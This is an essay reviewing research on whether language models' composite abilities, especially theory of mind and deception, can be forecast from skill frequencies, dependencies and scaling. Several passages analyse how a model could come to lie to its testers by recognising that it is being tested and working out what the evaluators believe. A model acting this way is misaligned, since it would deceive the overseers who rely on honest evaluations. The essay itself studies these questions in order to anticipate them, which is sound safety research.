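| Skills requested | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-4, share of skills shown | GPT-3.5, full marks | GPT-3.5, share of skills shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 96% | 53% | 75% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% | 20% | 59% |
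| 4 | 52% | 88% | 8% | 54% |
| 5 | 36% | 86% | 4% | 51% |
| 6 | 29% | 84% | – | – |

Larger models did better within the same family. On pairs of skills, the LLaMA-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters got full marks on 5%, 22% and 28% of questions. But these percentages depend heavily on the grader. When the largest LLaMA-2 model graded its own answers on pairs, 90% got full marks.

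Yu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was combining skills in ways absent from its training text. They removed the 17 most common skills and deducted marks from answers that named a skill. GPT-4 then got full marks on 12% of five-skill questions and 8% of six-skill questions. They estimated that the training text would contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations on a given topic and at most 0.1% of the six-skill ones. The five-skill result is weak evidence of novelty. In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) put the five-skill estimate at 11% for a training text of 2 trillion tokens, which is close to GPT-4's 12%, and noted that GPT-4 might have been trained on more. The six-skill result exceeds its estimate by a much wider margin.

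### Testing whether the parts predict the whole

The product rule fits the Skill-Mix results fairly well when each skill's reliability is measured in texts where the models were already combining skills. When asked for four skills, GPT-3.5 showed each one about 54% of the time, so the rule gives about 8.5% (0.54⁴) for all four together, and the observed figure is 8%. For GPT-4 and five skills, the rule gives 47% and the observed figure is 36%. A forecaster, however, would have to start from how well a model uses each skill alone.

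Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts that each showed one skill, and its success with single literary and rhetorical skills rose from 52% to 87%. From that 87%, the product rule predicts 76% for pairs of skills, but the model succeeded only 15% of the time, slightly less than the 17% before training. For three skills the rule predicts 66%, and the model never succeeded. The format explains some of the gap, since a pair of skills had to fit into one sentence. Another model, Mistral 7B, improved more on pairs, from 18% to 43%, but remained far below what the rule predicts from its 95% success with single skills.

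Training on combinations made a much bigger difference. Zhao and colleagues added texts that combined two or three literary or rhetorical skills, for a total of 13,957. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, from categories such as logic and theory of mind, which the models had practised only one at a time during this training. The success rate on combinations of three rose from 4% to 37% for LLaMA-2 and from 8% to 49% for Mistral. Mistral also improved from 1% to 26% on combinations of four, though no training text had combined more than three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining, which Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover.

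Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report a similar jump in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*. They trained a model on 4,000 single-skill instructions and evaluated it on WildBench, a test of complex requests. Its score rose from −22.75 to 23.91 when they included 500 examples that combined two skills.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) does not clearly show the opposite, because the model it tested had practised combining skills in general. This small Llama model learned two logical skills separately, each through a new token that stood for the skill, and the training texts for each token mixed the new skill with various others. When the model received both tokens together, it combined the two skills with high accuracy, though it had never trained on that pair.

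The first camp's inference therefore needs to account for the ability to combine skills, which is itself a component and is missing from any list of only the skills to be combined. A model can also acquire this ability after pretraining. A developer who trains a model to use metaphors and red herrings together may make it better at combining theory of mind with other skills, and the developer could not predict that improvement from counts of the pretraining text.

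### How scoring can make a gradual gain look sudden

The second camp often points to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute this evidence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the scoring rule creates such jumps. According to Quanta Magazine, the sudden improvement on addition problems became gradual when they gave partial credit for correct digits. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

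The experiments of Zhao and colleagues contain a clear example of the effect. They asked versions of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat for four skills drawn from the full list:

| Training texts added | Full marks | Share of skills shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40% |
| One skill each | 0% | 40% |
| One or two skills each | 1% | 54% |
| One to three skills each | 15% | 69% |

The share of skills shown rose by 14 points before the rate of full marks changed at all. Judging by full marks alone, a reader would conclude that training on the two-skill texts had no effect and that training on the three-skill texts suddenly created an ability.

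Some jumps remain even under a finer score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on two exam-style benchmarks during training, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the right answer. On both measures, performance rose sharply only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps and that others are real.

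Partial credit can be misleading too. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) warns against scores that ignore the structure of a task. In the gearbox lie, a model that gets four of the five components right might score 80% under partial credit, but if the one it misses is checking the claim against what the buyer knows, she may recognize the lie immediately. All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for finding out whether a model can deceive someone, but it gives very little warning that the ability is developing, so testers who want that warning should score the components as well.

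### Testing whether joint onset resists prediction

An ability can improve suddenly and still be predictable. A tester who found all five components of a lie at 0.8 and improving would have good reason to expect a sharp rise in successful lies. Similarly, if an ability starts to improve sharply at a particular pretraining loss in one model, testers can watch for the same loss in the next. That doesn't help with the first model to acquire the ability, which is the case developers most want to forecast.

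Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, offer a theory in which the jump is real and has a definite cause. In their model, two skills become linked when they have occurred together often enough in training and the network has learned the prerequisites of both. Links also carry over, so a network that can combine A with B and B with C can combine A with C. If each skill has $c$ links on average, the share $\gamma$ of skills that belong to one large connected group satisfies

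$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-c\gamma}.$$

When $c$ is below 1, the only solution is zero, and no large group exists. The group grows quickly as $c$ rises above 1. A task that needs $m$ skills succeeds with probability at least $\gamma^m$. For five skills, that minimum is 7% when $c$ is 1.5, 32% when it is 2, and 74% when it is 3.

A forecaster who knew $c$ could predict the jump very well. But Nayak and Varshney chose the number of skills and the required number of co-occurrences for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real language model. They also show that a task needing skills from several levels of difficulty can improve, level off and then jump again. If their account is right, a deception score that has stopped rising shouldn't reassure testers.

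A joint onset can also depend on a small detail of the training data. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses simple networks mathematically and shows that a network can learn two premises and still fail to combine them. One linking fact can then suddenly make many inferences possible. For example, a language model might have learned a lot about how companies test chatbots, and also detect odd features of its current conversation, without connecting the two. A few documents could supply the connection. Rydel's theory predicts when such inferences appear, but using it requires detailed knowledge of the data's structure.

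Other failures make sense only in hindsight. Okawa and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for animals in unusual colours. It could recolour lizards and goldfish, but when they asked for a recoloured panda, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training pictures didn't include pandas in different colours. This is plausible, but few people would have thought to check for such pictures beforehand.

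The best evidence of real unpredictability comes from training the same model several times with different random starting values. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the results sometimes fall into two groups, with some runs acquiring an ability and others failing to. The runs share the same training text, so the frequency of abilities in that text can't explain the difference. But the average over many runs can improve gradually, so a forecaster might still estimate the chance that a given run will succeed.

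The second camp is therefore right that the joint onset is hard to predict at present. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the components, the thresholds or the links between them, which researchers could in principle measure. Variation between training runs would be the only uncertainty left for a forecaster who knew everything about the data.

### Whether random mixing suits deception

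Arora and Goyal's assumption that texts combine skills at random also implies that combinations of uncommon skills are rare in training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one passage in 100 has a character who holds a false belief, one in 200 has a character who hides a goal, and one in 500 has a character who tells a lie. If these were independent, all three would occur together in one passage in 10 million, or only about 100 times in a training text of a billion passages.

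But writers don't put them together at random. People in stories usually lie to protect a hidden goal, and often someone believes them. If half of the passages with a lie also involve a hidden goal, and half of those include a false belief, the joint frequency is

$$\frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

The same training text would then contain 500,000 examples, 5,000 times as many. If a model needed 1,000 examples to learn the combination, it could not learn it under the first estimate but probably would under the second.

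There is evidence that real skills cluster in this way. Wei and colleagues describe a few combinations as very common and most as rare. In their tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 36.3 on WildBench after training on examples that combined skills as they occur together in real instructions, and 30.8 after training on examples that paired skills at random. Clustering also weakens the case that GPT-4 produced new combinations on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues estimated how many combinations the training text contained by multiplying the skills' separate frequencies, which assumes that the skills are independent, and they could check that assumption only for pairs.

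For ordinary human lies, clustering probably makes the ability appear earlier, because the components appear already combined in fiction. A common enough pattern, such as a villain reassuring a victim, might behave like a single quantum with its own use frequency. The frequency view would then hold for that pattern even if deception in general is a composite. But a pattern the model learned from villains may not carry over to other situations, and Arora and Goyal's guarantee applies only to texts like those in training.

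A language model that lies to its testers needs a much less common combination of abilities. It has to apply facts about language models to itself, work out what the testers believe, and choose its answer accordingly. Novels contain plenty of lying but very little of this kind of self-knowledge, while technical articles about language models contain the relevant facts but little lying. Assuming random mixing may well therefore overstate how often these abilities occur together.

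Skill-Mix also differs from deception because its prompts include the name, definition and an example of each skill, whereas a model that lies for its own reasons has to recognise which skills it needs. The skills in a Skill-Mix answer can also be independent, since a metaphor doesn't have to depend on a red herring in the same sentence, while the components of a lie depend on one another. If the model is wrong about what the buyer has noticed, it will probably choose the wrong claim, however good it is at making claims sound convincing.

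## Whether frequency or dependence between skills sets the order of learning

A model probably learns grammar before belief tracking, but this could be because grammar is useful more often or because belief tracking depends on it. The forecasting recipe relies on the first explanation. If the second matters more, a forecast of when the model learns belief tracking could be wrong even if we knew exactly how often the skill would help, because the model has to learn grammar first.

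### The implicit curriculum

Some of the best evidence on learning order in real language models comes from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* The paper hypothesizes that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them, even though nobody sorts the training text by difficulty. It calls this order an "implicit curriculum".

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French, naming a country's capital, and saying who received the apples in a short passage. Most composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

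They gave these tasks to checkpoints of ten models from four families (Pythia, Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task's onset was the first checkpoint at which the model got 80% of the answers right. They ranked the tasks by onset in each model and compared the rankings for all 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first, followed by switching between capitals and lower case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation. The hardest reasoning tasks and many composites came last.

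A composite came no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases it came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. All three of these last exceptions involve giving a first letter. The researchers' example of that simple task uses a whole sentence, while their composites use single words, so the simple version may have been harder. The figure of 54 may also slightly overstate support for the rule, because ties count as following it. The checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, so a composite and its parts could easily share an onset.

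The agreement between models is much weaker when onset is defined relative to each model's own best score on a task. The average correlation was 0.53 with the threshold at half of the best score and 0.50 with it at 80%, and for some pairs of models it was close to zero. The researchers suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can pass one without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best score is 10% passes the halfway threshold at 5%.

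That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold. But under a fixed threshold, all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking, so two models' rankings agree more when the models fail the same tasks. Some of the 0.81 therefore probably reflects which tasks are hard rather than when models learn them.

The researchers also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks without using any test results for those tasks. They represented each task as a vector by averaging a model's internal activity while it answered correctly, and predicted a composite's curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The average R² ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across the models, where 1 is a perfect match.

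When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error in accuracy rose by 0.135, from about 0.11 to 0.24. Yet R² often barely fell, and in two models it rose. This can happen because their R² measures whether the predicted and actual curves move together, which they can do even at very different heights. The simple tasks predicted reasonably well when a model would improve at a composite task, but poorly how accurate it would be. This fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that combining skills is partly a separate ability.

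A developer couldn't use this method to forecast when deception will first appear, because the vector has to come from a model that already gets the answers right.

### Two explanations for a shared order

The models in this study were trained on different text. LLM360's Crystal, for example, was trained on much more code than its sister model Amber, but the orders in which they learned skills had a correlation of 0.87. Dependence between skills would easily explain this, because a model will struggle to write plurals in capitals before it can form plurals, whatever text it is trained on.

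Frequency could also explain why the models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying an earlier word helps with prediction in almost any document, while translating into French helps in very few, whether or not the collection contains a lot of code. If the skills have roughly the same frequency ranking in every collection, the models should learn them in roughly the same order. The researchers didn't measure frequency, so their results can't rule this out.

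Even the finding that models usually learn parts before composites is weak evidence of dependence, because the parts are usually more common too. For example, most plurals aren't written in capitals. The two views lead to different predictions only when a part is rarer than the composite that needs it, or when researchers make them equally common.

The tasks are also very different from deception. Most are exercises with strings, facts and logic. In one of the more social tasks, the model has to work out who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late", which it can do without considering what anyone believes.

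Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked a model's loss on individual tokens while it trained on 300 billion tokens of text. For a typical token, most of the improvement came in one fairly short stretch of training, and example tokens improved at similar times in three separate runs. Common tokens improved earlier on average than rare ones. Tokens that the model could predict from the last few words also improved earlier than tokens that required a long stretch of context.

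Both findings are relevant to belief tracking. In the detective novel, a page separates the butler moving the letter from the inspector's return, so predicting "desk" requires a long context, and the model may learn this prediction late for that reason alone. Token frequency, like topic frequency, doesn't measure use frequency. "Desk" is a common word, but we can infer little from that about how often a model needs to track an inspector's beliefs.

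### Experiments that hold frequency constant

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. It still learned them from shortest to longest. Frequency can't explain that order, but dependence may not either. Longer expressions are harder, so a network might take longer to learn them even if learning the short ones didn't help.

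In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a skill's difficulty from the effect of its dependence on other skills. They trained a small network on three puzzles about strings of 32 bits. The first asked whether the number of 1s in positions 1 and 2 was odd or even, the second asked the same about positions 3 and 4, and the third asked about all four positions together. The third answer follows from the first two, because the total is even when they match and odd when they differ. The network saw all three puzzles equally often, but it began to improve on the third only after it had mastered the other two.

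They then replaced the third puzzle with one about positions 5 to 8. The new puzzle was just as common and involved just as many positions, but the first two puzzles didn't help with it, and the network took much longer to learn it. So the original third puzzle was easier because the network had already learned its parts.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a more extreme case. Their composite puzzle covered 16 positions and combined four simpler puzzles that covered four positions each. Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of all five puzzles, 27 learned the composite, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

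The onset formula, $D = \tau/p$, implies the opposite. The composite made up a fifth of the mixed data and all of the narrow data, so the networks trained on the narrow data should have learned it after a fifth as many examples. Its frequency made no difference because the networks couldn't learn the puzzle from scratch in the time they had. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that the successful networks solved the four parts in one layer and combined the answers in the next. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

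The researchers describe their task as fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a broad collection of text first. Odd-or-even puzzles are also unusual because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance. Partial learning helps more in belief tracking, where a model that predicts characters will look where they left things will often be right and can improve from there. Language skills therefore probably depend on each other less than the skills in these puzzles do, though the experiments don't show how much less.

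### The Domino model

Progress on one skill can also be delayed until a network has learned another, even if the first doesn't require the second. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect. They trained a network on two unrelated puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. If the network had learned them independently, the rarer puzzle should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and most of the progress on it came after the network had finished learning the common one.

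They trace it to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. With the simplest optimizer, each skill pushes on the parameters in proportion to its frequency, so a rare skill improves slowly from the start. Language models usually train with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the adjustments. In an extreme version called SignGD, every parameter moves by the same small amount at each step, and the push on it determines only the direction. The common skill has the stronger push, so at first it determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned the common skill, that push fades and the rare skill gets full-sized steps. In their simulations with SignGD, a rare skill never took more than about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. With Adam, the delay was between those of SignGD and the simplest optimizer.

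The Domino model applies this to a long list of skills, each much more common than the next. The network learns them one at a time, and each takes the same amount of training. In the notation used earlier, the training needed to reach the skill with rank $n$ is

$$t_n \propto \frac{1}{p_n} \propto n^{\alpha+1} \ \text{ for independent quanta}, \qquad t_n \propto n \ \text{ in the Domino model}.$$

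Skills are learned from most to least frequent both when they are independent and in the Domino model, but the timing is different. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the 100th skill takes 25 times as long as the 10th when the skills are independent and 10 times as long in the Domino model.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a safety forecast. In the earlier Roman numeral example, the onset of belief tracking was at a trillion tokens if it helped on one token in a billion. With the same $\alpha$, the Domino model puts the onset at about 170 billion tokens, within the 300 billion that the Pythia models were trained on. A forecaster who assumed independence would wrongly expect those models never to acquire belief tracking.

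Language models are unlikely to follow the Domino model exactly. Far down a power-law list, neighbouring skills have almost the same frequency, so one can't dominate the next. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 puzzles, the loss mostly fell at a rate between the two models' predictions. They note that the Domino model implies equal exponents for parameters and data. The original Chinchilla study found exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and a later reanalysis found 0.34 and 0.37. Liu and colleagues consider the reanalysis more in line with their model, but they don't claim that the model fully describes how language models scale.

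This kind of waiting may even help justify treating quanta as independent. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) argues that when frequencies follow a power law, a network learns common skills so much faster than rare ones that they hardly interfere with each other. The skills can then behave almost independently even though they share parameters. This wouldn't apply to a skill that depends on another.

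### When dependence changes the order

Liu and colleagues also worked out what happens when skills do need one another. Let $u_i$ be the amount of skill $i$ that a network has yet to learn. In their equations, it falls at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{B_i\,p_i\,u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed of learning and $N_0$ represents wasted effort. The fraction without $B_i$ is the skill's share of the network's learning, which is larger for skills that are common and mostly unlearned. $B_i$ is a factor that holds the skill back until the network has learned its prerequisites. In one simulation, the second of three skills needed the first, and the third needed the second. The first was the rarest and the third the most common, but the network learned them in the order of dependence, which was exactly the reverse of their frequency order.

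The equations can also describe a skill that needs only one of several others, whereas Nayak and Varshney count a skill as learned only when the network has all its prerequisites from the level below. The difference could matter for deception, since a model that can fool the car buyer with stock phrases doesn't need to learn to track beliefs first.

Minniti and colleagues show that frequency can affect whether a network learns a simpler skill before one that depends on it. In their puzzles, the answer to a composite depended on the answer to a simpler puzzle. When composites were 1.1 times as common as the simpler puzzles, the network learned the simpler ones first. When composites were five times as common, it learned most of the composites first, apparently by finding a direct solution that didn't use the simpler puzzle. Frequency and dependence can therefore both affect the order of learning.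 Learning the simpler puzzle makes the composite easier to learn, but if the composite is common enough, the network can learn it first.

To take dependence into account, a forecaster needs to know which skills depend on which. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how language models learn a series of skills, uses a map of these dependencies for skills from child development. A language model rates each link from 1, where a child can often develop the later skill independently, to 5, where the earlier skill is an essential foundation. Someone could draw a similar map for belief tracking, but a network's prerequisites may differ from a child's.

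Networks don't always learn arithmetic in the order a person would expect. People add numbers starting with the units, and can get the lower digits right without working out the thousands. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to write sums units first, but replaced the thousands digits in the training data with random ones. The transformers then failed to learn any of the lower digits.

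Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked inside networks that were learning ten standard algorithms, such as binary addition. They checked whether each network had worked out intermediate results, such as the digit to carry. Networks often represented some of these results well before their answers improved noticeably. They didn't always learn the results in the order of the algorithm's steps, and some results appeared at the same time as others they should have depended on.

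Dependence between skills is difficult to test from a model's answers alone. A model might represent internally who was in the room long before it can answer questions about it. A tester relying on answers would then date that skill too late and might conclude that belief tracking was learned first.

### Changing what a model learns first

If dependence matters, teaching a model useful prerequisites should make it learn the skills that depend on them earlier, even if the later training text stays the same. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tried something close to this in *Logic Before Language*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before any ordinary text, including steps such as deriving "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". They then discarded the parts of the model specific to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion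 tokens of educational web pages.

The researchers tested the logic-trained model on 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum study. It reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model that had skipped the logic training. By the end of training, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. Both models trained on the same web pages, so the frequencies of skills in those pages can't explain the gap.

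The kind of early training also mattered. A model that began with a similar amount of sorting and other simple procedures finished at 76.8%, slightly worse than the one with no early training. A model that began with sequences of nested brackets reached 80.3%. These differences barely showed in the loss. The bracket and logic models were equally good at predicting web text, and both were only about 1% better on a standard measure than the model with no early training.

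Cheng and colleagues did only one full training run of each kind and used only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%. The models could also have learned the tasks in the same order even if one had a higher average. The model may have learned a specific prerequisite from logic, such as keeping track of what each symbol stands for, or logic may simply have given it a better starting point.

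Either explanation is a problem for the forecasting recipe, because a forecaster who estimates $\tau$ from one model can't assume that it applies to another model with different early training, even if both are then trained on the same text.

### What each view predicts for a social ability

Belief tracking would be a good test case because researchers could change its frequency in the training text separately from that of its likely prerequisites. Suppose these prerequisites are following objects from place to place and remembering who was present. Stories in which everyone sees everything could teach both without requiring the model to track a false belief. Researchers could then train several models on text with slightly different amounts of these stories and of false belief stories, and compare when each model passes the false belief task.

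| Change to the training text | If only frequency matters | If belief tracking depends on these skills |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many passages that require belief tracking | Onset after about half as much text | Little change while the model lacks the prerequisites |
| Fewer stories about objects and who was present, with the same number of belief passages | Little change | Later onset |
| The same stories, but with those about objects and who was present moved to the start | Little change | Earlier onset |

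The Domino model would change the first prediction. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, doubling the frequency would make the onset come after about 60% as much text, since the skill would move up the list but still be learned only after those above it. A mixed view like that of Minniti and colleagues predicts that all three changes will have some effect, and that the prerequisites will matter less as belief passages become more common.

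Models passing the false belief task late in training would fit either view, because passages that require tracking a false belief may be rare and the task also has several steps.

One could make the same comparison for lying. If frequency sets the order, a model that reads a great many successful lies could learn to produce them before it can track beliefs in general. If lying depends on belief tracking, adding more lies to the training text shouldn't produce that order, except for lies that work as stock phrases.

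For these tests to be fair, before seeing the results, supporters of the frequency view need to estimate how often belief tracking helps, and supporters of the dependence view need to name its prerequisites. Otherwise, if belief tracking appears late, the first group can say that it must have helped less often than they thought, and the second can add another prerequisite.

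## Whether theory of mind is one ability

The onset formula applies to a single skill with a single use frequency. If theory of mind is such a skill, people who do well on one test of it should usually do well on the others, and a model that starts to pass one test should start to pass the others at about the same time. Psychologists have checked the first prediction many times. Researchers have only recently begun to check the second, mostly with false belief stories.

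### How well the tests agree in people

Two common tests of theory of mind for adults are the Strange Stories, in which people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, and Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which they look at a photograph of someone's eyes and pick a word for the person's state of mind. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between the two across 27 samples, so someone's score on one test barely helps predict their score on the other.

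Some studies find better agreement. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a vision study in which 89 people also took both tests, found a correlation of 0.42 between them. But Eyes test scores also correlated at 0.35 with scores on control stories about physical events, which don't require thinking about anyone's mind. So the two tests may agree mainly because both depend on reading skill or general intelligence. The sample also mixed children with adults, and since adults did better on the Eyes test, age differences probably raised the correlations.

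Weak correlations don't prove that the tests measure different abilities, because a noisy test won't correlate strongly with anything. Still, *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* describes a growing consensus among psychologists that the usual definition is too vague, and proposes dividing theory of mind into components before measuring it.

### Children who hear more talk about minds

The evidence from children is more favorable to the frequency view. *Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings* describes a 13-month study of three- and four-year-olds and their parents. The children whose parents talked more about mental states understood false beliefs better. A one-year study of 224 children found a similar link.

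Parents who often talk about thoughts and feelings may differ from other parents in many ways, so these studies can't show that the talk itself made the difference. Training experiments are better evidence. According to *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, preschoolers did better on false belief tasks after researchers exposed them to more talk about mental states. Deaf children with hearing parents, who encounter less of this talk, do worse on these tasks than other children. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* reports that training in verbs about knowledge and belief also helps. It adds that language and theory of mind may help each other develop, though language seems to have the stronger effect.

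*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points out that when a young child says "I think it's a dog", "I think" often just means "maybe". Hearing sentences like this may not teach a child that beliefs can be false. Sentences about what another person thinks are rarer in children's speech and appear only at about three or three and a half. Even then, children find such sentences difficult. In one experiment, researchers told three-year-olds that a woman said she had found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse. Asked what the woman had said she found, the children consistently answered "mouse".

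This evidence suggests that the amount of relevant language matters. It doesn't show whether the language teaches one ability or several, since more practice would help in either case.

### Forty-one models and the false belief stories

Trott and colleagues gave their 192 false belief passages, including the one about David's wine, to 41 open models. They counted a model as sensitive to what a character knows if its relative probabilities for the two places depended on whether the character had seen the move, after allowing for the passage's wording. Only 14 models qualified, even though the criterion is fairly easy to meet. A model that makes "garage" somewhat less probable when David watches the move can qualify even if "garage" remains its first choice every time.

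The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, chose the right place in 74.5% of passages. The average across all 41 models was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People chose the right place 82.7% of the time.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would match people. But Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, and these scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to reach human accuracy, at least among models of that generation.

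### What the word "thinks" does

Performance depends heavily on whether a passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, at the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B was right on 94% of false belief passages with "thinks" but on only 19% of true belief ones. That is, the model usually preferred "garage" even when David had watched Marta put the wine in the fridge.

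Accuracy figures don't fully show how the models behave, so the table below converts them into how often each model chose the place where the character originally left the object. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would choose that place 100% of the time when the character missed the move and 0% of the time when the character saw it.

| OLMo 2 model | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move |
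|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

What the character saw changed the 13B model's choices by only 13 percentage points with "thinks" but by 44 points with "goes to get", even though the model's false belief score was much lower with "goes to get". Its 94% score with "thinks" came mostly from a tendency to choose the original place regardless of what the character saw.

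The table also shows more benefit from scale than the true belief scores alone. Averaged over the two wordings, the character's knowledge made a difference of 3 points for the 1B model, 15 for the 7B, 28 for the 13B and 46 for the 32B. People's accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. Larger models in this family therefore seem to track knowledge better, even though they also have a stronger bias after "thinks". The exact scores are less certain. The 13B model's average accuracy here is 64%, about ten points below the figure from Trott and colleagues, who tested the finished model and calculated word probabilities differently.

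The bias probably comes from how people use the word "thinks". If someone says "Anna thinks the shop is open", a listener may suspect it is shut, because a speaker who was sure it was open would more likely say "Anna knows". "Thinks" therefore often comes before something doubtful or false, and a model can learn this pattern without learning to work out who saw what.

People have the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" on people was close to the middle of the range for the models, but whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. They conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain the human bias, but don't currently explain the whole human ability.

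### Adding and subtracting "thinks" inside a model

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether this bias has an identifiable cause inside a model. They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which behaved very differently with the two wordings. They recorded its internal activity at the last word of matching passages that differed only in whether they used "thinks" or an action such as "goes to get", then subtracted one set of activity from the other. The difference, which they call a "think vector", represents how the change of wording affects the model's internal activity.

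Next, they added this vector to the model's activity or subtracted it while the model read new passages. They built the vector for each of the 12 stories from the other 11, to keep details of the story from leaking into the test. The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12.

Adding the vector to a "goes to get" passage made the model behave more as if it had read "thinks". It did better when the character had a false belief and worse when the belief was true. Subtracting the vector from a "thinks" passage had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that information tied to the wording causes the bias, though it comes from one model and only two kinds of wording. However, adding the vector to false belief passages that already had "thinks" made the model less accurate, perhaps because the addition disrupted its other processing.

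This matters for the frequency view because the statistics of mental-state words may explain the bias, which is a shortcut on the test, much better than they explain theory of mind. A model sees many sentences in which "thinks" introduces something doubtful, and these may be enough to teach it the bias. Far fewer sentences require it to remember who was out of the room. A model that has the shortcut also has less to gain from tracking beliefs.

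Even the shortcut requires a model to know where the wine really is, because its answer has to conflict with the facts. Rivière and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" appeared quite late in the pretraining of OLMo 2 13B, although the word is very common. Around the same time, the model also got better at false belief passages that don't contain "thinks". Both changes made it choose the original place more often. It may have learned a general template for this kind of story, in which the character always looks in the wrong place. To test this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training models on text that leaves out the classic false belief stories.

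### How late the ability appears

Models pass grammar tests long before they pass the false belief task. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that covers 67 grammatical phenomena. The model passed 80% within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 12 times as much text, 300 billion tokens or more, before its score on the false belief task stayed above chance.

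Their main text gives a ratio of about 25, but the percentages beside it, 0.05% and 12.5% of training, give 250. If 0.05% is a misprint for 0.5%, the ratio of 25 is right and also fits the appendix figures. A range of 12 to 25 is therefore more credible than 250.

The exact ratio is not very meaningful because the thresholds differ, with one at 80% and the other just above chance. The false belief score also seems to combine true and false belief passages. At the end of pretraining, the 7B model was right on about 84% of the true belief passages and only 30% of the false belief ones, so it was above chance overall even though it got most of the false belief passages wrong.

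Rivière and colleagues compared families of models trained on very different amounts of text. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and stayed at chance at every size, up to 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens and did no better. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B, trained on 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens, improved, and they did so towards the end of the first stage of pretraining. A model seems to need both enough parameters and enough text.

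The quantization model predicts this pattern for a rare skill, but a composite ability could also produce it if some of its components are rare or hard to learn. OLMo 2's training text also differs from Pythia's in content, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference.

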